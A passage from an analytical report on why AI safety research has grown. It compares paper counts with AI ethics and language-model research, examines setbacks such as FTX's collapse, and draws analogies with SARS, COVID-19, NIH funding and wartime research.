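If no single field is similar enough, analysts can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several fields, with weights chosen so that the average follows the same path as safety before the event. For example, if safety's share rose from 1.0% to 1.3% before the event, while one field went from 1.0% to 1.1% and another from 1.0% to 1.5%, an equal mix of the two would match it exactly. Any gap that opens between safety and the average after the event is the estimated effect.

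Both methods assume that the comparison would have kept pace with safety if the event had never happened. Nobody can observe that, so analysts check whether the two grew in parallel beforehand. The event also must not affect the comparison field indirectly, for instance by drawing its researchers into safety. The rules for counting papers must stay the same in both fields.

### AI ethics at the same conferences

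AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions, is the best available comparison. Silva and Oduro used the same models and instructions to identify both safety and ethics papers at the same ten conferences.

| Field | 2020 | 2025 | Change in share | Growth in share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | 34 papers (0.5%) | 1,282 papers (6.4%) | 5.87 points | 13-fold |
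| AI ethics | 318 papers (4.6%) | 1,213 papers (6.0%) | 1.44 points | 1.3-fold |

Ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of papers. Its share rose by 1.44 percentage points, while safety's rose by 5.87, a difference of 4.43 points. Relative to their starting shares, safety grew about ten times as much as ethics.

This is good evidence that general growth in AI research isn't the full explanation, since larger conferences, AI writing tools and wider interest in AI should all have helped ethics too. It also weakens the idea that chatbots simply gave researchers something new to study, because ethics researchers could study them as well. But chatbots may have created more new work in safety, where attacking and training language models became major topics.

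The comparison can't rule out outside causes aimed only at safety, which include most of the government institutes, donors' safety grants and open letters about extinction. Silva and Oduro argue that safety became dominant through political and monetary influence, but their counts of papers don't test that.

The difference between safety's share and that of ethics could also reflect researchers moving from one label to the other. Each time a researcher writes a safety paper instead of an ethics paper, the difference is affected twice, because safety's share rises and that of ethics falls. The change of topic can be small. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper on training models without exposing private data is ethics, while one on extracting private data from a large language model is safety.

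Their data give a rough upper limit on this movement. From 2023 to 2025, 11.3% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers over the whole period. Suppose former ethics researchers kept mentioning such harm at the old rate and nobody else in safety ever did. They would then have written 11.3/77.8, or about 15%, of safety papers, which is 186 papers in 2025. Moving those papers back to ethics would cut safety's lead from 4.4 points to 2.6. The share of safety papers mentioning such harm was almost as high in 2020–22 (10.6%), which suggests no sudden influx from ethics. However, people who change fields may also change how they write abstracts, so the true number could be higher.

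Research can also stop being labeled as safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a safety topic and became a standard way to build chatbots. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counted 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and argued that it grew so much because it had stopped being a safety topic.

### A rival count with a different answer

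A count by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) is much less dramatic. HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to find papers on four topics at six conferences, all of which are also in Silva and Oduro's data. The table combines its figures with those in HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

| Topic | Papers in 2025 | Growth since 2021 | Growth since 2022 | Growth since 2023 |
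| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security and safety | 641 | 3.0-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Fairness and bias | 462 | 3.1-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Privacy and data governance | 248 | 1.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Transparency and explainability | 405 | 2.1-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.0-fold |

Here, security and safety grew more slowly than fairness when measured from 2021 or 2022, and only slightly faster when measured from 2023. Privacy's result depends even more on the starting year, because its count fell from 150 in 2021 to 92 in 2022 before rising to 213.

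The counts differ most for 2024. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers more than tripled that year and ethics papers didn't. In Stanford HAI's count, security and safety grew 1.89-fold and fairness grew 1.92-fold, so a comparison with fairness would show no growth specific to safety.

I put more weight on Silva and Oduro's count because a keyword search can't distinguish "bias" meaning unfair treatment from "bias" meaning statistical error, while a language model reading the abstract usually can. The keyword results also vary in ways that are hard to believe, with the share of papers on all four topics in 2024 falling from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS while rising from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML, a very similar conference. However, Stanford HAI's category is broader, so both counts could be roughly right. In that case, the exceptional growth was in work on advanced language models rather than in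 everything people call safety.

The Stanford data also show why a synthetic control may not be possible. A synthetic control is a weighted average of the comparison topics, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and security and safety had more papers than each of the other three topics in every year from 2019 to 2022. Comparing growth rates instead of totals doesn't help, because security and safety grew the least of the four topics over those years.

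### Robustness, privacy and language models

Robustness research may be a closer match for AI safety than ethics is, since it is technical and often involves attacking models. ETO found that US authors' articles on adversarial machine learning, which includes much of this work, fell by 9% from 2019 to 2024, while their AI safety articles rose by 66%. The ratio of safety articles to adversarial machine learning articles therefore rose to 1.8 times its 2019 level. That rise may be partly due to researchers switching fields, since people who attack image classifiers can easily move to attacking chatbots. The two groups of articles also overlap, because ETO's very broad definition of safety includes robustness.

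By contrast, ETO found that articles on AI and information privacy by US authors rose by 183%, almost three times the percentage increase for safety. But privacy research had its own outside causes, such as data protection law. In a business survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 60% of organizations said the EU's data protection regulation influenced their responsible AI practices. At the conferences Silva and Oduro studied, privacy stayed near 22% of ethics papers, so the number of privacy papers grew about fourfold from 2020 to 2025, while the number of safety papers grew 38-fold.

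Research on large language models is probably the most demanding comparison, because it benefited from the same new models. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that language-model articles grew by 886%, or almost tenfold, from 2019 to 2024. Silva and Oduro's safety papers grew 17-fold from 2020 to 2024. Safety grew only about 1.7 times as much as language-model research, far less than its tenfold lead over ethics. The databases and starting years differ, so 1.7 is a rough figure. Many safety papers are also about language models, and this overlap makes the two fields look more alike.

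Language-model research also had many newcomers. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) examined 16,979 papers and found that new authors made up half of all first authors in 2023. Much of safety's growth may therefore be part of a wider move into language models, with safety taking a somewhat larger share of the newcomers than other topics did.

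### Can one worldwide shock explain different countries?

ChatGPT's release was news almost everywhere, but safety research grew at very different rates in different countries. From 2019 to 2024, safety articles with a US author rose by 66%, and those with a Chinese author rose by 365%. The last column of the table divides the Chinese growth factor by the US one, which for safety gives 4.65/1.66 = 2.8.

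| Subject | Growth, United States | Growth, China | Chinese growth relative to US growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All AI | 35% | 119% | 1.6 |
| AI safety | 66% | 365% | 2.8 |
| Autonomy, including self-driving vehicles | 28% | 268% | 2.9 |
| Adversarial machine learning | −9% | 105% | 2.3 |
| AI and information privacy | 183% | 504% | 2.1 |
| Large language models | 288% | 691% | 2.0 |
| Natural language processing | 17% | 71% | 1.5 |

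China's faster growth in AI research as a whole explains part of the gap. On a logarithmic scale, the gap in ETO's figures for all AI is about 47% as large as the gap for safety. The rest may not be specific to safety, because China's lead was just as large in autonomy research, which has little to do with ChatGPT.

A worldwide shock can also produce very different percentage increases in countries that start from different levels. ETO counts 11,829 articles for the United States and 6,772 for China over the six years. If each country's yearly output rose in a straight line, the United States went from about 1,480 articles to 2,460, and China from about 400 to 1,860. Yearly output then rose by roughly 980 articles in the United States and 1,460 in China, which are much closer than the percentage increases of 66% and 365%. One event that drew in similar numbers of researchers in both countries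 could account for most of this pattern.

The country figures are less favorable to the idea that local recruitment drove the growth. Among the nine countries in ETO's top ten for both AI safety and AI as a whole, safety research grew least in the United States (1.2-fold) and the United Kingdom (1.5-fold), adjusted for each country's growth in all AI research. Many of the best-known safety organizations are in those two countries. Safety research grew 1.9-fold in France and 2.0-fold in Japan. If researchers mainly brought in people near them, it should have grown more in the countries with the most established organizations. But ideas can cross borders, and ETO's definition is so broad that the dedicated field could be recruiting strongly without much effect on the totals.

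All these country figures should be read with caution. ETO's Almanac covers only articles with English titles or abstracts, and ETO warns that its figures for China need especially careful interpretation. If Chinese researchers started publishing more of their work in English, the count would rise even if their total output did not. ETO's earlier analysis implied about 13,500 safety articles by US authors from 2018 to 2023. The new edition has fewer for 2019 to 2024, although output should have been higher in 2024 than in 2018. Between the two editions, ETO improved its information on authors' affiliations.

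Monthly data would be a better test. A worldwide shock should raise safety research in every country at about the same time, whatever the size of the effect, but a total for 2019 to 2024 can't show the timing.

### What a setback should look like

Surviving the loss of one backer is, on its own, only weak evidence that a field's growth is self-reinforcing, because growth from a strong outside push should also survive if other backers remain.

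How the loss changes over time is more informative. Suppose a setback costs a field 40 people and nobody replaces them. If each member brings in 0.25 more people a year, the field will be 40e^(0.25 × 3) = 85 people smaller after three years than it would otherwise have been, because those 40 would have recruited others. If members recruit nobody, it will still be 40 people smaller. A self-reinforcing field can therefore keep growing while falling further behind where it would have been. To measure that gap, researchers need a comparison group that didn't suffer the setback.

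### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his associates had been major backers of AI safety. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a *New York Times* report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, many of them focused on safety. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic rather than a grant. The loss was large for nonprofits because FTX's charitable Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, about two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in 2024.

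The collapse also briefly delayed other funding. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient) announced a temporary pause in most of its long-term grantmaking and expected to ask many applicants to wait a month or so. But it promised to honor its existing commitments and to consider FTX's grantees for funding. It later gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, enough to pay 15 people about $50,000 each. It recorded its support for affected organizations separately.

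The field kept growing. MATS still ran its program the following summer, and Anthropic's safety staff more than doubled by 2025. The number of papers at leading conferences also increased in 2023, but many were due within a few months of the bankruptcy, too soon for lost grants to have much effect. Most of the effect should have appeared in 2024, when the number of papers more than tripled.

ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX failed, so yearly totals can't separate their effects. The FTX collapse might have slowed growth substantially while ChatGPT more than made up for the loss, or it might have done little harm because another donor stepped in. In the second case, the field survived with outside money, so its survival isn't evidence that it could sustain itself.

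### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar work, Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence, and some other members moved to different teams at OpenAI.

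Safety papers doubled the next year, but one team was too small to affect that total much. McAleese's headcounts can't show how many jobs were lost when the team closed, because he made the first before it existed and the second after it closed.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify the titles of OpenAI's research posts from 2016 to 2025, and found that safety's share was rising despite the closure. But there were only 59 posts, about six a year, so one extra safety post would raise the share in an average year by 17 percentage points. The same analysis found a falling share at Anthropic even though its safety staff had grown, so a company's blog posts are a poor guide to how many people it employs on safety.

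The departures are better evidence that experienced researchers could find other jobs than that the field could recruit new people. When Leike moved to Anthropic, the field's headcount stayed the same. The team's closure might have helped recruitment, if the publicity alarmed people or if former members started new groups. OpenAI released GPT-4o the week of the resignations, and Anthropic was expanding, so a later rise in applications or hiring could have had several causes.

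### The institutes' changes of purpose

In February 2025, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. In June, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused more on industry standards and American competitiveness. Neither government closed its institute. McAleese counted their staff only after these changes, so we can't tell from his figures whether anyone left.

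Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that Chris Fall had left as head of the US center in July 2026, after three months and without a public explanation. One resignation is weak evidence about the center's work, and President Trump had ordered new government tests of AI models only a month earlier.

Stanford HAI's country figures could easily mislead someone looking for an effect on research. Papers from the United States on its four topics fell by half, from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while papers from the United Kingdom rose from 67 to 103. A simple difference-in-differences would suggest that the American change of purpose did enormous damage.

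A center with about ten staff can't plausibly have caused the loss of almost 400 conference papers in a few months. China's total jumped from 322 to 812 in the same year, so I suspect Stanford HAI changed how it assigned papers to countries. It had already raised the 2024 totals for the United States and China, originally 669 and 268, by about a fifth. Other events in 2025 also make the effects of the changes hard to isolate, including the release of new reasoning models and the tripling of Coefficient's technical grants.

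### Which setback gives the cleanest test?

FTX's collapse is the most promising of the three setbacks, if researchers compare individual organizations rather than yearly totals. The bankruptcy came from fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange, not from the progress of safety research or a change in the danger from AI. By contrast, the Superalignment team ended amid a dispute about safety itself, and the institutes changed course because of politics and new government priorities. FTX's failure also hit some organizations much harder than others, while ChatGPT's release reached all of them at once.

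Researchers could match the organizations that relied on FTX with others of similar age, size and subject, then follow the staff of both groups and the people those staff went on to train or hire. If affected organizations shrank but their former staff soon found other safety jobs, the field was good at keeping people. If the affected group also trained fewer newcomers over the next few years, and nobody else trained them instead, the loss would have grown, as expected if the field's growth is self-reinforcing.

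Even this test would have flaws. FTX's grantees may have been newer and riskier than organizations with other donors, and so more likely to fail anyway. Open Philanthropy's help would hide some of the damage, and its pause would have hurt the comparison group. ChatGPT may also have helped some kinds of organization more than others. With only about 70 organizations, a few that closed or expanded for unrelated reasons could change the result.

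## What happened to other fields when the outside push ended?

Each of AI safety's setbacks removed one backer, while new models, publicity and donations kept pushing the field. Other fields have lost most of their outside push, so they are a better guide to what lasts without it. Coronavirus research lost its push when an outbreak ended, US biomedical research when Congress stopped raising its budget, and wartime engineering when the war ended. Activity collapsed in some of these fields and continued for decades in others.

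### How a short push can have a lasting effect

In a threshold model, a temporary push has a permanent effect only if it carries a field past its critical size, above which the field grows without help.

Suppose 20% of a field's members leave each year, and a field of N people recruits N²/2,500 new ones. The square means that each member recruits more people in a larger field, perhaps because newcomers can find more mentors and jobs there. With 250 people, 50 leave and 25 join, so the field shrinks. With 750 people, 150 leave and 225 join, so it grows. The two flows balance at 500, the critical size. (A real field would eventually run out of recruits, which this model ignores.)

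The field in the table starts with 300 people. In the second and third rows, an outside driver brings in another 100 people a year for a while and then stops.

| Length of the push | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No push | 251 | 226 | 177 | 81 |
| Two years | 457 | 450 | 430 | 352 |
| Three years | 457 | 550 | 574 | 723 |

After two years of the push, the field is just short of the critical size, and it starts shrinking as soon as the push stops. A third year brings it to 550 members, and it then grows without help. That extra year directly adds only 100 people, but by year ten the field has 371 more members because of it. Near the critical size, though, the field changes slowly. Between years 3 and 5, it shrinks by 4% after a two-year push and grows by 4% after a three-year push, so someone looking only at those headcounts might conclude that it had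 levelled off in both cases.

The outside and inside explanations of growth can both be true in this model. Without the three-year outside push, the field has 81 people in year ten. With the push but no recruitment by members, it has 83. With both, it has 723, so there is no good way to say what percentage of the growth came from each cause.

The critical size also depends on conditions that people can change. In this example, it is 2,500 times the share of members who leave each year. If permanent jobs cut departures from 20% to 10%, the critical size falls to 250, and the original 300 people would have been enough without a push. If departures rise to 25%, it becomes 625, and even the three-year push leaves the field too small. Some demand may also outlast the push. If that demand brings in ten people a year, the critical size drops to about 444, and the field that had only two years of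 help survives.

### Coronavirus research after SARS

SARS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, infected more than 8,000 people by 2003 and killed 774. It then disappeared, so it is an unusually clear example of an outside push that ended.

Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Coronavirus*, searched a large index of scientific journals for research articles whose titles named a coronavirus or a coronavirus disease. Researchers published fewer than 100 such articles a year before 2003, then 290 in 2003 and 679 in 2004, but far fewer in 2005. MERS, another coronavirus disease, appeared in 2012, and the count rose again, reaching 340 in 2016 before falling to 273 in 2018.

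Coronavirus research lost most of the growth that followed SARS but stayed larger than before. Coronavirus articles averaged 0.77 of every 10,000 articles in the index before SARS, then rose to 8.41 in 2004 and were down to 2.46 in 2016. MERS explains some of the later activity. But *Collaboration Network and Trends of Global Coronavirus Disease Research*, which put the SARS peak in 2005, found that the number of articles held steady from 2010 to 2019. The threshold model predicts this if a little demand remains, because a field below its critical size then settles at a low level instead of vanishing.

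*Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* (Kagan, Moran-Gilad and Fire, 2020) used a database of more than 35 million papers to track research on nine diseases. Research on SARS surged and then fell sharply after 2005, whereas research on HIV and hepatitis B and C held fairly steady. Researchers with more than one paper on SARS had written an average of 3.84 papers on it, compared with 6.31 for the equivalent group in HIV research. SARS researchers had the least experience, with a median of four years since their first publication.

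The obvious difference is that HIV and hepatitis kept infecting people. Kagan and colleagues also suggested that a lack of funding may have caused the decline, since money for SARS and MERS research had followed a similar pattern. These explanations are hard to separate because the end of an outbreak removes both the patients and the reason to fund research.

### Who stayed in COVID-19 research?

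COVID-19 drew in far more researchers. In *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021) found 720,801 people in the Scopus publication database who had published on the disease by August 2021. Among authors with at least five full papers in their careers, 245,222 published on COVID-19 for the first time in 2020. By the same measure, HIV research had never gained more than 17,968 authors in a year.

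Many of these people already had research careers. Half of the 720,801 had published at least five full papers, and 28% of the authors studied did their COVID-19 work mainly outside the three specialties in which they usually published. One expert on solar cells wrote about infections among healthcare workers. Researchers like this can enter a field quickly and leave it just as quickly, because nobody has to create a job for them.

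Scientists' attention to COVID-19 certainly fell. *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature* extended the count to August 2024, by which time about two million authors had published on COVID-19. It reported a sharp fall in new COVID-19 publications as the pandemic ended. Of the 100 most cited papers published in 2020, 65 were about COVID-19. That number fell to 24 for 2021, 19 for 2022, seven for 2023 and five for 2024.

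These figures don't measure what share of the authors stayed. A researcher who wrote ten COVID-19 papers in 2020 and one in 2024 has cut back without leaving, and many may never have stopped their earlier work. Ioannidis and colleagues said their data could not distinguish people who had switched subjects from those who had added one.

Researchers who had switched to COVID-19 had a reason to return to their earlier work. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025) describes a study of more than 25 million papers, which found that the further scientists move from their previous work, the fewer citations their new papers tend to get. COVID-19 papers received some extra citations because of interest in the disease, but not enough to make up for those lost by switching.

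Long COVID, in which symptoms persist after an infection, could have kept more researchers working on COVID-19, because it still needed treatments when the emergency was over. According to *Long COVID Research, 2020–2024*, it accounted for only 8,928 of 389,571 COVID-19 publications, or 2.3%. That share understates its importance in later years, since nobody could study long-lasting symptoms at the very start of the pandemic. Even so, the continuing need for treatments was not enough to hold most of the research effort.

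### A doubled budget and the freeze that followed

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the country's biomedical research. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. The government then held it roughly flat while inflation reduced its value. By 2007, it bought 10.9% less research than in 2004, according to *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009). *Expansion fever and soft money plague the biomedical research enterprise* (2018) found that flat budgets had reduced the doubling to a 14% increase, after inflation, between 1999 and 2015.

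Freeman and Van Reenen give application figures for the main NIH grant to individual scientists and its equivalents. Adding first-time and experienced applicants together gives these totals:

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | 20,483 | 6,266 | 31% |
| 2003 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 30% |
| 2006 | 29,221 | 6,061 | 21% |

By 2006, the NIH was making fewer of these awards than before the doubling began. Applications kept rising after the doubling ended, partly because scientists who feared losing their labs applied more often. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter article by Freeman and Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that by 2007 successful scientists were submitting about two proposals for each award.

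New awards can drop even if the budget only stops growing. Suppose every grant lasts four years and the value of new grants has been rising by 14% a year, about the pace of the doubling. In the first year of a freeze, the agency can spend on new grants only the money freed by expiring ones, which is the amount it awarded four years earlier. New awards therefore fall to 1/1.14³, or about 67%, of the previous year's level.

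Something similar happens to jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen describe the number of working scientists with this equation:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

A hypothetical field of 1,000 scientists, 5% of whom leave each year, grows by 100 a year until it reaches 1,500. In its last year of growth it needs 170 newcomers, 70 to replace people who leave and 100 to expand. The following year it needs only 75 replacements, so openings fall by more than half even though the field hasn't shrunk.

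Most of the harm fell on young researchers. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen estimated that no more than 20–30% of those in the 2000s could expect academic research posts. This decline began before the doubling, which didn't reverse it. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18% over the period, while the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13%.

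The extra money may not have bought a matching amount of research. The number of biomedical papers published by US laboratories kept growing after 1999, but at about the same steady rate as before. Freeman and Van Reenen cautioned that the papers might have been better, or that growth might have slowed without the money. They recommended gradual increases because the disruption from expanding tends to rise faster than the expansion. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people hired in a year, hiring 500 people in one year causes five times as much disruption as hiring 100 a year for five years.

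Senior biomedical scientists staff their laboratories with students and postdocs, some of whom then seek grants to hire students and postdocs themselves. *The Biomedical Workforce in the US* uses the field as an example of positive feedback for this kind of reason. But training more scientists didn't make Congress provide more grants. So a field's recruitment can be self-reinforcing while its funding still depends on outsiders.

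Teitelbaum (2016), in *Falling Behind?*, identified five cycles of this kind in US science since the Second World War. In each, alarm about a shortage of scientists led the government to expand the supply, and enthusiasm or demand faded a few years later. Cold War fears set off the first three cycles, a technology boom the fourth, and the NIH doubling the fifth. Each cycle lasted 10 to 20 years, according to an Inside Higher Ed article on the book. In Teitelbaum's account, the poor prospects of people trained during a boom discourage younger students from going into science, which helps set off the next alarm.

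Teitelbaum's wider claim, that the United States has no general shortage of scientists, is more controversial. One critic in the article pointed out that science and engineering graduates earn more than others. The labor researcher Hal Salzman, who agrees with Teitelbaum, replied that a real shortage raises pay and attracts students, as it did in petroleum engineering. By that test, experienced AI safety researchers are in short supply, since employers are bidding up their salaries, but that doesn't mean beginners will find jobs.

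A sector may also get little sympathy when its boom ends. Teitelbaum, quoted in a Physics World review, observed that Congress did not seem responsive to talk of a funding crisis from researchers whose budget had doubled only a few years before.

### Wartime research and the places that kept their lead

The best evidence for lasting effects comes from the Second World War. The US government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities and spent about $7.4 billion in today's money. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat linked these contracts to patent records and compared counties and technologies that received a lot of the money with those that received less.

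NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), which summarizes an early version of a study by Gross and Sampat, reports that patenting in the most heavily funded combinations of county and technology surged during the war, fell back to its earlier level afterwards, and then began a long period of growth. A check in the late 1940s would have suggested that the push had no lasting effect. By 1970, US patenting in the wartime technologies was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France. The later version of the study, *America, Jump-Started* (2023), also found long-run effects, and ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023) describes them as lasting through the 1970s.

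Jobs followed the same pattern. Places with twice as many patents from the wartime program had 60–65% more jobs in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

The growth was concentrated in counties that had already patented heavily in the same technologies before the war. This fits the threshold model well, since the same push should carry a large cluster past its critical size and leave a small one below it. The temporary fall in patenting fits less well, because a cluster above its critical size should have kept growing. Perhaps people stayed and kept their skills, but patented less while they found peacetime uses for them.

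However, the outside push didn't fully end. The places that had done the wartime work gained universities, private inventors and federally funded research centers. Federal research spending also rose enormously between 1956 and 1962, around the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik. If much of the new money went to the same places, part of the apparent persistence came from a second outside push. The comparison with Britain and France doesn't remove this problem, because American spending during the Cold War could have widened the gap too.

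### Nanotechnology and relabeled research

Fields can also appear to boom and fade because researchers change what they call their work. Freeman and Van Reenen mention the US Nano-Technology Initiative as one of several smaller bursts of funding for a favored subject. Nanotechnology deals with matter at a scale of billionths of a meter. Many chemists and materials scientists already worked at that scale, so they could qualify for the money by describing their existing projects as nanotechnology.

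Suppose 1,000 scientists study nanoscale materials, and 200 of them call their work nanotechnology. If a funding program persuades the other 800 to adopt the word, a keyword search will show fivefold growth even though nobody has joined the field or changed topic. If those 800 drop the word when the program ends, the search will show an equally misleading collapse.

Relabeling affects how we judge whether a field lasted, as well as how much it grew. A researcher who would have continued the same project without the program looks like someone the program recruited and kept.

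### What the lasting cases had in common

The fields that lasted were still in demand after the outside push ended. HIV researchers still had patients to help, and electronics companies still had customers after the war. But long COVID shows that a continuing need is not always enough to sustain a field. Someone also has to fund the work, and researchers have to prefer it to their previous work.

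Institutions mattered too, because they let people in a place or field keep training and hiring each other. The wartime program strengthened universities and companies that could use its results for other purposes. SARS research seems to have had a smaller lasting effect. Many of its authors left the field after a few papers, although those who stayed kept it above its old level.

It is less clear that permanent jobs determine whether a field lasts. They reduce departures, which lowers the critical size in the threshold model. But the scientists who came to COVID-19 from other subjects often had secure posts, and those posts let them return to their old work. A permanent job helps a field last only if the person in it keeps working on the subject. In biomedicine, by contrast, many people wanted to stay but there were too few permanent jobs.

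A handful of cases can't prove any of these conditions. The cases also use different measures, such as papers, patents and jobs, and some kinds of output may fade faster than others.

### How far AI safety resembles them

Models are still improving and donors' budgets are still rising, so the outside push behind AI safety's growth has not ended. Nobody can yet tell which of these fields AI safety will follow, but it resembles each in different ways.

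| Case | How AI safety is similar | How it differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SARS | Alarm brought in new researchers | The disease vanished, while AI is still advancing |
| COVID-19 | Established researchers could enter without new jobs | Many had to move only a short distance from earlier work |
| NIH doubling | Funding and training are growing quickly | Companies, governments and several donors share the cost |
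| Wartime research | New institutions have appeared, and industry can use some results | Most of the institutions are only a few years old |
| Nanotechnology | Researchers can present existing work under a popular label | The narrow paper counts classify abstracts by content, which limits relabeling |

Different parts of AI safety may develop as different earlier fields did. The machine learning researchers behind most of the new conference papers most resemble the researchers who wrote about COVID-19, because they could return to other subjects without losing their jobs. But switching was probably easier for them. Someone who went from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots has less reason to go back than a solar-cell expert who tried epidemiology. Companies that sell chatbots will also want some of this work for as long as people use chatbots.

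Dedicated safety organizations have more in common with biomedicine after 1998. They depend heavily on grants, and they train newcomers who then need grants or grant-funded jobs. If AI keeps advancing, demand for their work should last longer than demand for SARS research did. If progress stalls, public alarm and donors' wealth could fall together, much as the end of an outbreak removed both the need for research and the money for it.

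Even a plateau would be hard on newcomers. Suppose a field of 1,100 people loses 10% of its members a year. It needs 385 newcomers a year to grow by 25%, but only 110 to stay the same size. MATS alone might supply about 240, more than twice what the whole field would need at a plateau. Some fellows would already have had safety jobs, and the program would probably shrink as its own funding tightened, but fellows who had entered during the boom would still be looking for work. If Teitelbaum is right about earlier busts, their experience would also discourage students from following them.
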